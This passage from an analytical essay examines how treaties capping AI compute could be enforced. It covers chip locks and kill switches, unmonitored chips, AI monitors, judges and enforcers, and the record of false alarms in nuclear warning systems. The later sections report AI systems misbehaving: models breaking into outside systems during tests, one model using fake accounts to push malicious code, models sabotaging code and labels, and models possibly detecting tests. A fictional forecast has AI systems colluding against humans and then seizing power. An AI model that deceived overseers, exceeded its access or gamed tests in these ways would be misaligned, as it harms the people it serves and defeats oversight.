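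If somebody tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside. It could also blow thousands of tiny fuses to permanently disable the chip. The designers keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely. A rival that gained control of the updates could stop the chips but could not use this mechanism to destroy them.

A state could also use flexHEGs to bind itself, by committing its own chips to a set of rules that even it could not cancel for a fixed period. Its rival could verify the commitment through the chips. This is similar to Schelling's driver throwing away the steering wheel where the other driver can see. If two states each feared committing first, they could take turns, locking a small share of their chips each time. Each could also promise to renew well before its commitment expired, so that a failure to renew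 would give the other some warning.

The commitment would not be permanent. A state with its own chip factories could start making chips without the enclosure, and the locked chips would matter less as the unlocked ones accumulated. Petrie and colleagues think this shift would at least be gradual.

### Cutting the power

Existing chips lack such enclosures, but anyone can switch off their power. The draft from Scher and colleagues would require chips to be powered off whenever the technical body cannot be sure that they are obeying the rules. Inspectors or approved devices would then check that the chips stay off.

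In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of proposals for enforcing AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider complete shutdown reliable even if every other check leaves some doubt. They reason that every monitored chip is in a known building, where the operator can cut power to all the chips from a single point. This stays true if the cap falls and smaller facilities need monitoring too, although monitoring more facilities costs more.

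That is convincing as engineering, but the operator works in the accused state, whose police control the building. A government that expelled the inspectors could leave the power on, whereas licensed chips would stop within days or weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not sovereignty objections, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or how to respond to a violation. The draft agreement would also let either state veto the technical body's order to switch off.

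### Is "off" always safe?

A licensed chip is fail-safe because it stops when it loses contact with the licence office. If an earthquake destroyed the office, many training runs would halt, but they could resume once a backup office took over. Perimeter, by contrast, was fail-deadly, because losing contact with the General Staff during an attack could lead to a launch.

Some failures would be harder to reverse. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, chips that depended on them would stop permanently once their licences ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted copies of the keys in several places. A flaw in the locking circuits could also block lawful use, and a new licence would not fix it.

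More importantly, a fail-safe design assumes that stopping is harmless. That is nearly true for a training run, but not for a chip that a hospital uses to read scans or an army uses to track incoming missiles, and the same model of chip can do all of these jobs. If the data centre in the example had also served hospitals, they would have lost its services for two months because of a mislabelled weather simulation. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, note that an operator can disconnect anything from one chip to a whole data centre, and that broader shutdowns may do more collateral damage.

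The harm is also a problem for the state that wants the device, because it lowers *L*/*D*, the limit given earlier on the chance of a false trigger. Suppose *L*, the loss prevented, is 5 and *D*, the damage to State B from a false trigger, rises from 8 to 100 as B's own firms and hospitals come to rent chips in State A. The highest acceptable chance of a false trigger then falls from 62% to 5%. A shutdown rule that seems tolerable when both states sign could become too dangerous a few years later, even if false triggers become no more likely.

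One remedy is to let some work continue without a licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset", a sort of bill of rights for chip owners, which could permit small clusters and particular approved models. A hospital could then keep using an approved model while training stopped. But a permission that nobody can revoke is risky if the model later proves dangerous. Exemptions would also weaken the deterrent, because State A would lose less from the shutdown.

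Slowing chips down instead of shutting them off can leave too much computing power. Ansari describes a proposal in which chips fall to 1% of their normal performance when a licence expires. At that speed, a data centre with 50,000 chips could still complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months.

Military chips are a harder problem, because no government is likely to let a rival shut down chips that its air defences need. A government would probably demand an exemption for its military data centres, which would make them an obvious place to hide a forbidden run. In their draft, Scher and colleagues suggest relying more on automated checks at sensitive sites and giving foreign inspectors less access. Those sites would then have the greatest need for trustworthy hardware, even though states are least willing to accept it there.

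### What could be ready, and when?

In theory, firmware licences are the quickest option. In April 2024, Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that existing chips might support licences within a year. The H100 seemed to have the necessary security features. But Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the tamper resistance of firmware licences as low, which matters here because the chips' owner would be a state with good laboratories.

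Progress on the hardware has been slow. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant advance since a 2024 study of secure chips, and still expected ideal solutions to take two to five years. In April 2026, Ansari rated how close 20 mechanisms were to use. Physical inspection and coarse monitoring of electricity use were ready, but on-chip counting of operations, hardware off-switches and flexHEGs still needed research and development. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters were designed for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat.

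Ansari cites an estimate that the new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. If work started now, that would happen between mid-2032 and late 2034. If compute needs kept falling threefold a year, a task that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ by mid-2032. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, could do that in less than five days.

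Adding equipment to existing chips might be quicker. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that engineers could design and test one kind of flexHEG for this in under two years. Scher and colleagues expect that installing it would take another year or two if inspectors already know where the chips are. Until then, Scher and Thiergart argue, physical access can often replace the missing technology. An agreement signed soon would therefore start with inspectors and power switches, which leave people the most discretion.

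Among the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include kill switches:

- the draft from Scher and colleagues
- the survey by Scher and Thiergart
- *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues
- *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre

Three documents include firmware licences: the Scher and Thiergart survey, the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and a verification report by Ben Harack and colleagues. Only Scher and Thiergart list both. Four require an authority's approval before training: the draft agreement, Miotti, Aguirre and Harack. The other two, one by Akash Wasil and colleagues and one by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concentrate on verification and include none of these measures.

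These counts depend on how the proposals are labelled. Koopmanschap and Barten do not list the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues under kill switches, although it proposes caps that stop chips automatically. A proposal may also include a kill switch that is not automatic, as in MIRI's draft, which has a consensus rule.

### Chips that nobody can switch off

All of these mechanisms work only on chips that have a lock or are in a monitored building. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, ensuring that new chips go to those sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They find that existing proposals mostly address preventing violations at monitored sites, and they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the cap falls.

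New chips are easier to control because few companies can make them. In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require checks on where advanced chips are. The industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them, though he had nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If new chips also needed licences to run, hiding them would achieve little because they would soon stop working.

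Older chips are the main gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of that million are presumably in ordinary commercial use, but nobody can show that all of them are.

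Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, an image-classification program recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, about enough for 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. The table shows what each size of facility looks like, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and how long it would take to reach two possible caps if its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed.

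| H100s or equivalent | How visible is the facility? | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | Satellites usually find it, unless someone conceals it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Its cooling units resemble those of a hotel or supermarket | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | It fits in a 12-metre container | 9½ months | 790 years |

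Even the container could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti and Aguirre propose caps of 10²⁷ FLOP, which only a very large hidden facility could break quickly enough to be useful. The higher cap is much easier to enforce, but it permits training runs a thousand times larger.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But deliberate concealment would make detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A state could also divide a training run among several small sites. Scher and Thiergart expect better methods of distributed training to let many data centres work as one.

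The threat of shutdown might deter State A from using hidden chips, even if the chance of discovery is small. If its secret facility were discovered, the licences on its declared chips could lapse, and those chips might be worth far more to it than the hidden ones. But switching off the declared chips would not stop a training run on the hidden chips or delete the resulting model.

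## Could an AI system judge violations and impose penalties on states?

A chip can count its own operations, but somebody still has to look for hidden data centres, decide whether a 2% gap in the records is a breach, and apply any limits on research. Officials did this kind of work under past laws and treaties, and some used it to let violators off. An AI system could take it over in any of three roles.

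| Role | What the AI system does | What people still decide | What a faulty system could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Flags suspected breaches | Whether the breach is real and whether to punish it | Miss a breach or waste inspectors' time |
| Judge | Issues a finding that starts sanctions | Whether to carry the sanctions out | Start sanctions against a state that complied |
| Enforcer | Judges breaches and controls the means of punishment | Nothing, once it is running | Attack a state that complied, or seize power |

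### Monitors that flag breaches for people

The main reason to use an AI monitor is that it can read far more than human inspectors can. The American company Anthropic has already used its Claude models this way on its own records. After discovering in mid-2026 that Claude models had gained access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests, it searched 481 million transcripts of its models' work. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with simple signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one a minute would need about 77 working years to read them all. The search found four break-ins, all of which the company already knew about, and no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

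An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four. It missed a batch of files that Anthropic later found while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A treaty monitor would have the same weakness. It could search only the records it received, and a cheating state would have reason to withhold some.

An AI monitor might also protect secrets better than a human inspector, who would remember what they had seen. State A could let the monitor read classified training records, allow it to report only whether the run stayed under the cap, and then erase the monitor.

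In the earlier game, even a monitor that caught every breach would not deter State A if State B still punished only a fifth of them. A monitor would help more if B had been holding back because it doubted the evidence. It would also make it harder for B's government to pretend it knew nothing, although growing evidence did not stop American presidents from certifying Pakistan.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

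AI could also prevent violations instead of detecting or punishing them. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build their AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) to follow orders unless an order would breach a chosen treaty. If a government told such an agent to set up a training run above the cap, the agent would refuse and continue its other work. The idea extends an earlier proposal for "law-following AI", in which agents would refuse to break the law.

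*Treaty-Following AI* warns about "henchmen", AI agents that serve their government loyally but ignore the law. Some human officials would refuse to help violate a treaty or would tell a newspaper about it. Others would fear foreign sanctions or the end of their careers if politics changed. An AI agent might have none of these reservations. The article cites experiments in which machines obeyed requests to cheat much more often than people did. A henchman might also break a treaty without being told to, because it judged that its government would benefit. Other states could not easily tell this from a deliberate violation by the government, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith.

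In the game, an agent that refuses to help A cheat removes that option, so B's reluctance to punish no longer matters. But A could still give the work to human engineers or a different agent. B would have to check that A had neither available, which brings back much of the inspection the scheme was supposed to reduce. The article also leaves aside agents that private companies use, and companies do most of the world's AI training.

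The agents would also have to interpret the treaty. Suppose a treaty caps each training run at 10²⁴ FLOP without defining a "run". State A trains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, stops for a month, and then resumes training it with 9 × 10²³ more. On a literal reading, these are two legal runs. But the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the usual rules of interpretation, also requires a reader to consider the treaty's purpose, which suggests one illegal run of 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Treaty-Following AI* considers both the Vienna rules and special rules with a tribunal for disputes. A tribunal would be sensible, but people would then be deciding the hardest cases.

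### Judges whose findings start sanctions

An AI judge would be useful mainly because the accused state could not block its findings. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States or China could block findings on the council. A different treaty could have sanctions start by default after a finding by an AI system that the parties had agreed on.

The two states could also test an AI judge before they signed the treaty. They could give it thousands of invented cases, including the one with the split training run, and see which ones it judged to be violations. If they disliked the rulings, they could change the treaty's wording. They could then freeze the model so neither side could alter it. No human tribunal could give as much advance notice of its rulings. This would make an AI judge better suited than a meter to limits on research, provided it ruled on real cases as it had in the tests.

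However, it would have no power over governments that refused to apply the sanctions, as Russia and China did in the case of Iran.

Countries other than the two superpowers could impose the penalties. Middle powers, meaning countries that could not win a race to superintelligence, could form a coalition against any state that kept racing. They could start with tighter export controls, then escalate to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes, and complete economic isolation. An AI system's finding of a violation could plausibly trigger some of these steps, but not all.

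Export controls are the easiest to automate, because the coalition could write export licences that lapse after an adverse finding. They could also hurt a violator, because a few companies dominate parts of the chip supply chain. MIRI points out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips, and that two of the three companies that dominate the market for those chips' memory are Korean. But export controls would work slowly, since the violator would still have the chips it had already bought.

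Targeted sanctions could be partly automatic. Banks already use software to check payments against lists of sanctioned people, and an AI judge could add names to such a list, but it would first have to attribute the breach to somebody.

A broad embargo could start by default unless members voted to stop it, but it would be hard to keep in place. According to MIRI, most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, so members would have strong reasons to abandon it. Complete isolation should probably always need a vote, because it would do so much harm if the finding were mistaken. The accused superpower would have had no part in building the judge, so it would have no particular reason to accept the judge's findings.

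MIRI's list of penalties escalates from sanctions to cyberattacks on the project, and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. A judge could start sanctions, but the cyberattacks and the action against hardware would need someone or something with the power to carry them out.

An AI judge might also update the FLOP limits as algorithms improve. MIRI would let the agreement's technical body change the limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, and the change would stand for 30 days unless the council objected. An AI system could make such changes quickly in response to new research. But if the same system also judged who had crossed the limits, a state could suddenly be in violation without having done anything new, so it would be safer for people to keep control of the limits.

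### The enforcer that rival states have never had

The case for giving an AI system control of the weapons themselves starts with the fact that no institution enforces agreements between great powers. Ordinary contracts work largely because a state will punish whoever breaks them, but great powers have never trusted an institution with enough force to do the same to them. Anni Leskelä notes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that in standard theories of international relations, this lack of reliable commitments causes wars that neither side really wants. For example, a rising power may promise to be gentle later, but it cannot bind its future governments, so a declining rival may decide to fight while it still can.

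The American states solved this problem among themselves by giving a federal government control of armed force. An AI enforcer could, in theory, solve it for the United States and China. It would follow the agreed rules for as long as it ran, and neither side could bribe it or wait for a successor, as they might with a human judge. It would also meet Schelling's hardest condition, because the two governments could not cancel a penalty after a breach, even if both wanted to.

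It is hard to imagine a president or a general secretary agreeing today to let an AI system judge violations and impose penalties. They may plausibly become more willing if AI systems already run much of both countries' armed forces, since they would be extending trust they had already given. But leaders could come to trust a system through habit, without good evidence that it deserved their trust.

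Leskelä doubts that AI systems could easily make believable commitments. Systems produced by training are much harder to read than the ones early writers on the subject often imagined, which could predict each other's actions by reading each other's source code. Similarly, scientists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* but still mostly cannot explain how they work together. People may even have an advantage over separately trained AI systems, because people share an evolutionary history that adapted them to judge each other's honesty.

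To get around this, several AI systems could together build an arbitrator, with far more computing power than any of them, to check whether their promises were sincere. All of them could watch its construction, so no single system could easily bias it. But Leskelä points out that nobody knows how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be, and that it might cost more to run than the agreements were worth. It would also only verify promises, which makes it closer to a monitor than an enforcer.

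Leskelä also expects commitments to cooperate to be easier to establish than commitments to carry out threats. Two parties who want a deal will both work to check it, but the target of a threat has no reason to help prove that the threat is real. Simple automatic devices can still make a threat credible because anyone can understand them, but they are too crude for a complicated contract. A treaty penalty falls in between because it is a threat that both states have agreed to, so each has a reason to help verify the part that binds the other.

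### The treaty enforcer in *AI 2027*

AI 2027, a fictional forecast from 2025, includes a treaty of this kind. By 2029 the United States and China have filled their arsenals with new weapons on the advice of their superintelligent AI systems. The two systems then propose a peace agreement under which a single successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. They design Consensus-1 together, supposedly with the goal of helping both countries flourish. International monitors watch as the Americans replace the chips that ran their old system.

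Consensus-1 is a compromise between the two old systems and serves neither country, although both governments believe it is a neutral enforcer. Neither of the old systems had the goals that its developers intended, and the two had been cooperating against the humans since the previous year. Consensus-1 behaves well for months while it gains control of more factories and robots, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

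The monitors in the story could confirm that the old system was gone, but they could not check the new one's goals. Only the two systems that had written the design were expert enough to judge it. One came from each side, but this gave no protection because the two systems had more in common with each other than with the people they worked for.

AI 2027 also makes the favourable case, arguing that anyone who could reliably align a superintelligence (make it pursue the intended goals) could also align one to a treaty. The two countries could then replace their old systems gradually. If one side backed out when the work was 30% complete, it would have to fight both its rival and the 30% of its own infrastructure that already obeyed the treaty. The new systems would also search their own countries for hidden data centres, which chip locks cannot reach.

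The story is evidence that such a failure is possible, but not that it is likely, because its writers chose to make both systems untrustworthy. But the favourable version depends on solving the alignment problem first, and the rival states would need good reasons to think it had been solved.

### How far can developers vouch for a model?

Nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training, what it will do in a new situation. The states therefore could not settle the matter by inspecting the enforcer's weights, though they could compare digital fingerprints of the weights to confirm that both countries were running the same model.

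Joint training could be sabotaged. State A could secretly add examples that teach the model to overlook A's breaches. AI systems that help with the training could also interfere. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, leading models covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Developers use labels like these to train and test other models.

Even a developer with full access to its own model can give only limited assurances about it. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that it had not noticed. The report acknowledged that the models might recognise tests more often than the company believed, and might have stronger hidden abilities. Anthropic raised its overall misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post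 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had also discovered an eleven-month gap in its screening for chemical and biological misuse.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

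That reassurance would not apply to an enforcer, which would have to be very capable to do its job. The states would also deliberately give it the means to do harm.

An incident from July shows why tests may not settle the question either. During a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better in the institute's tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested. If rival states tested an AI treaty judge on thousands of invented cases, they would have the same difficulty interpreting good results.

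When the institute replayed the scenario, it also found that Mythos 5 often called such an attack harmful if asked about it separately. A model could likewise describe a treaty correctly and then break it. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it was running without its usual safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a released model would behave this way.

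Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and the earlier break-ins partly to lax security. It also blames motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both would be serious faults in an enforcer, because enforcing a treaty is a narrow task. In the four break-ins, the testers had also wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. An enforcer that mistook a real attack for an exercise, or the reverse, could do enormous damage while trying to follow the treaty.

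In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game those tests.

Secrecy makes the problem worse between rivals. Anthropic showed METR a great deal of confidential material for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. China would want to see this sort of evidence before trusting an enforcer that an American company had helped to build, and the American government would have the same reason to withhold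 it.

Access does not guarantee agreement, either. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a company and a reviewer it invited can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, two hostile governments will probably disagree more often.

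### Does an enforcer only have to beat the alternative?

Supporters of an AI enforcer can reply that this standard of proof is too high. States sign treaties without being certain of each other's intentions, and a government that expects war, or expects to be far outgunned within months, might reasonably accept an enforcer it has some doubts about.

Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe without the enforcer, *r* the chance of one that the enforcer fails to prevent, and *q* the chance that the enforcer causes one itself. If all these catastrophes are equally bad, the enforcer is worth having when, roughly,

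*q* + *r* < *p*

If *p* is 20% and *r* is 2%, the enforcer passes as long as *q* is below 18%. Showing that is far easier than proving the enforcer safe, and the argument is good but limited.

But *p* should be the risk under the best available alternative, which may be much better than no agreement. If human inspectors and sanctions that start by default would cut the risk from 20% to 8%, the limit on *q* falls to 6%. An AI monitor might reduce the risk further with little danger, since people would check its findings.

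The comparison also has to include waiting, because states can install an enforcer later but may never be able to remove one. If another year of research would reduce *q* from 10% to 5%, and a year without the enforcer carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, waiting is clearly better. If that year carries a 10% risk, waiting is worse. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate *q*, and frightened leaders will tend to overestimate the risk of delay. Soviet planners were in a similar position in 1983, and most of the witnesses say that they still refused to hand the launch decision to a machine.

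### Who would be locked in?

Even an enforcer that worked perfectly could be a disaster for some people, because it would uphold whatever bargain its builders had made. The terms would reflect who held power at the time. If the AI systems that negotiated the deal were loyal to particular leaders rather than to their countries, those leaders could divide the world's wealth among themselves and use the enforcer to keep it. Most countries would have had no part in the negotiations.

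Past empires and dictatorships ended partly because rulers died, soldiers changed sides or rivals grew stronger. An AI enforcer with a monopoly on force would not age and would have no rivals. The US constitution that the states agreed to in the 1780s required them to return people who had escaped from slavery. Ending slavery throughout the country took a civil war and an amendment. An enforcer that applied the original text and accepted changes only when every party agreed might have preserved slavery for much longer.

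States could try to limit the danger by giving the enforcer control of only the compute cap, but that limit might not last. Once they trusted it with chips, they would have good reasons to add missiles, and then other disputes, since each addition would spare them the burden of competing. Even a narrow cap would tend to preserve the lead of whichever country was ahead when it took effect.

An expiry date would let later generations choose again, but it would weaken the commitment. If both states knew that the enforcer would switch off in 2050, each would start preparing some years earlier and suspect the other of preparing faster. A right to leave has a similar problem. MIRI's proposed agreement would let a state withdraw, but only after it had spent 12 months helping to neutralise its AI data centres. The other members could still act against it afterwards if it raced for superintelligence.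 People would make those decisions and could change their minds, whereas a state that had come to regard the treaty as unjust would have nobody to persuade if the enforcer were a permanent AI.

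## How often would an automatic trigger punish a state that had complied?

An automatic trigger is worth having only if *q*, the chance that it penalises a state that has complied, is low enough. Nobody has run such a trigger on an AI cap, so *q* is unknown. The closest record comes from the systems that the United States and the Soviet Union built to warn of nuclear attack. Both countries had strong reasons to make these systems accurate, and both had repeated false alarms.

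### Three false alarms

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run by the United States and Canada, gathers signals from satellites and radars and passes its analysis to other command posts. On 9 November 1979 its displays showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, describes how the alarm ended. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that the warning didn't fit the other evidence. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. In under six minutes they concluded that the attack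 was not real.

NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the popular account, in which somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that investigators had been unable to reproduce the fault after four months, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

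The next alarms came from a safety check. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a blank attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. On 3 June SAC's screen showed two missiles and then, 18 seconds later, many more. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report by Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains that SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack. Crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Officers soon realised the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing and the command posts were seeing different numbers, but they took half an hour to end the alert.

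NORAD then added software to catch the error. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the software did not immediately identify the fault when it recurred on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when satellites reported several American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment, and they found nothing wrong. But the satellites' visual images showed no launches, and Petrov reported the alarm as false. He doubted that the United States would attack without warning or start with so few missiles, and he knew that the system was new and not very reliable. A commission later found that the system's software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

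NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* gives the popular version, in which Petrov's decision "may have saved the world from an all-out nuclear war". Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The alarm had to pass through three higher command centres, and one of them would likely have recognised it as false. Even if the leadership had believed it, they would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible for a launch order to reach the missiles. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

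This conflicts with Korobushin's claim that the main aim was to launch on warning. Podvig accepts that Soviet forces could technically have done this, but argues it would have been extremely risky because their radars gave so little warning. He relies mostly on memoirs and interviews, since hardly any documents are available. Still, his account fits how little the General Staff seems to have done in response to the alarm.

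The table shows how two simple launch rules would have handled these alarms if no person had been able to intervene.

| Alarm | What failed | What stopped it | Rule 1: launch when a command post's display shows an attack | Rule 2: launch when satellites and radars both detect missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A simulated attack reached live displays | Officers compared the displays with the sensors | Fires | Does not fire if it reads the sensors directly |
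| June 1980 | A chip put false numbers into messages | Officers compared the displays with the sensors and each other | Fires on both days | Does not fire if it reads the sensors directly |
| September 1983 | Satellite software misread a signal | Petrov judged the alarm false | Fires | Does not fire, because the radars had nothing to detect |

None of the three would have set off a rule like Perimeter's, which required both nuclear explosions and a lost connection to the General Staff. A trigger makes fewer mistakes if it waits for the harm itself. But under an AI cap, that would mean waiting until the forbidden model existed.

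SAC's instruction to alert the bombers at any indication of attack was the nearest thing to an automatic trigger in these cases, and it caused two false alerts in four days. These did little damage because crews could switch the engines off again. Afterwards SAC told its duty officers to first compare NORAD's warning with sensor data under most conditions.

People can also stop an error by ignoring an order. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an order to go on alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, while the others recognised the mistake and did not. If computers had carried out the order, presumably all of the centres would have gone on alert.

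### How many alarms would be wrong?

Most false warnings never became famous. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 occasions in 1979 and the first half of 1980 when command posts conferred about a possible threat to North America. None of the threats was an attack, though the command posts brought in more senior commanders four times.

Even a good detector can give mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare, because nearly all of its readings come from times when nothing has happened. Suppose State A breaks an AI cap in 1% of months, and a detector catches 95% of violations and gives a false alarm in 1% of clean months. In 10,000 months there would be 100 violations, and the detector would catch 95 of them. It would also give 99 false alarms in the 9,900 clean months. So 99 of its 194 alarms, or 51%, would be false.

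State B could instead require two detectors to agree. If their errors are independent, both will catch a violation about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), and both will give a false alarm in only one clean month in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). About 99% of their joint alarms would be correct. But if a shared fault, such as a bug in software that both use, sets both off in 0.2% of months, it adds about 20 false alarms in 10,000 months, and the share of correct alarms falls to about 81%.

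| Detectors | Violations caught | Alarms that are right | Chance of punishing a fully compliant state within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 49% | 70% |
| Two, independent | 90% | 99% | 1% |
| Two, with a shared fault | 90% | 81% | 22% |

The last column matters most to a state deciding whether to sign. Even a 1% monthly error rate gives an 11% chance of a false trigger in the first year.

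The limit on *q* in the earlier game was 62%, or 12.5% if A had only a 20% chance of cheating without the device. Over a ten-year agreement, *q* is above both limits for a single detector, between them for the pair with a shared fault, and well below both for the independent pair.

The better a trigger deters violations, the larger the share of its alarms that will be false, because there are fewer violations to detect. If fear of the penalty cuts violations from 1% of months to 0.1%, only 9% of the single detector's alarms will be correct, and 30% of those from the pair with a shared fault, even though the detectors are as accurate as before. A government that saw mostly false alarms might conclude that the trigger was useless when it was preventing most violations.

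False alarms also become more likely as the number of sites grows. If each of 100 data centres had its own detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm each month, and errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given month would be 63%. A treaty that penalised the whole state for an alarm at any site would need much better detectors than a treaty that covered a single building.

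Proving that a detector was good enough would also be hard. To keep *q* below 12.5% over ten years, it must average fewer than about one false alarm per 900 months. To be 95% confident that it does, testers would need roughly 2,700 months without a false alarm, which is 225 years at one site. They could test 225 sites for a year instead, but they might still miss a fault that hits every site at once every few years.

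### Why multiplying the chances can mislead

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a disaster and works backwards through the events that could cause it. If several independent events all have to happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of several rare events is enough, the analyst roughly adds them. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a report for RAND, uses this method on a mistaken Russian launch through the "Dead Hand", or Perimeter. In Barrett's tree, such a launch requires all of the following:

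1. Russia has a working system.
2. Its leaders believe they are in a crisis and switch the system on.
3. Sensors detect an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow.
4. The bunker loses contact with headquarters at about the same time.
5. The officer on duty lets the launch proceed.

The apparent explosion could be a terrorist bomb or a meteor. Barrett cites an estimate that about eight asteroids a year explode somewhere on Earth with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT, and about one a year with at least 20 kilotons. In October 1990 American satellites recorded one over the Pacific as a possible nuclear event, and the Defense Department took several months to identify it. A cyberattack, a crime or a technical accident could cut the communications.

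Barrett gives no probabilities, but invented ones can show how a common cause would raise the risk. Suppose that during a crisis there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an apparent explosion and a 1 in 100 chance that the line happens to fail at the same time. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in a million. But a real bomb could also cut the line. If it did so half the time, the chance of both would be 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times as high.

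A crisis could make several of these events more likely at once. In one of Barrett's scenarios, the leaders switch the system on while heavy traffic and cyberattacks are already disrupting communications. The officer in the bunker would also be expecting an attack. The five conditions may therefore provide much less protection than five independent safeguards would.

The same problem limits the American practice of checking satellites against radars. Barrett points out that this check screens out errors in either type of sensor but not faults elsewhere, like the faulty chip in 1980. An unusual rocket could also fool both sensors. To count as independent, two detectors need separate software, communications and power supplies, and should preferably detect different physical signals.

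### Are such accidents inevitable?

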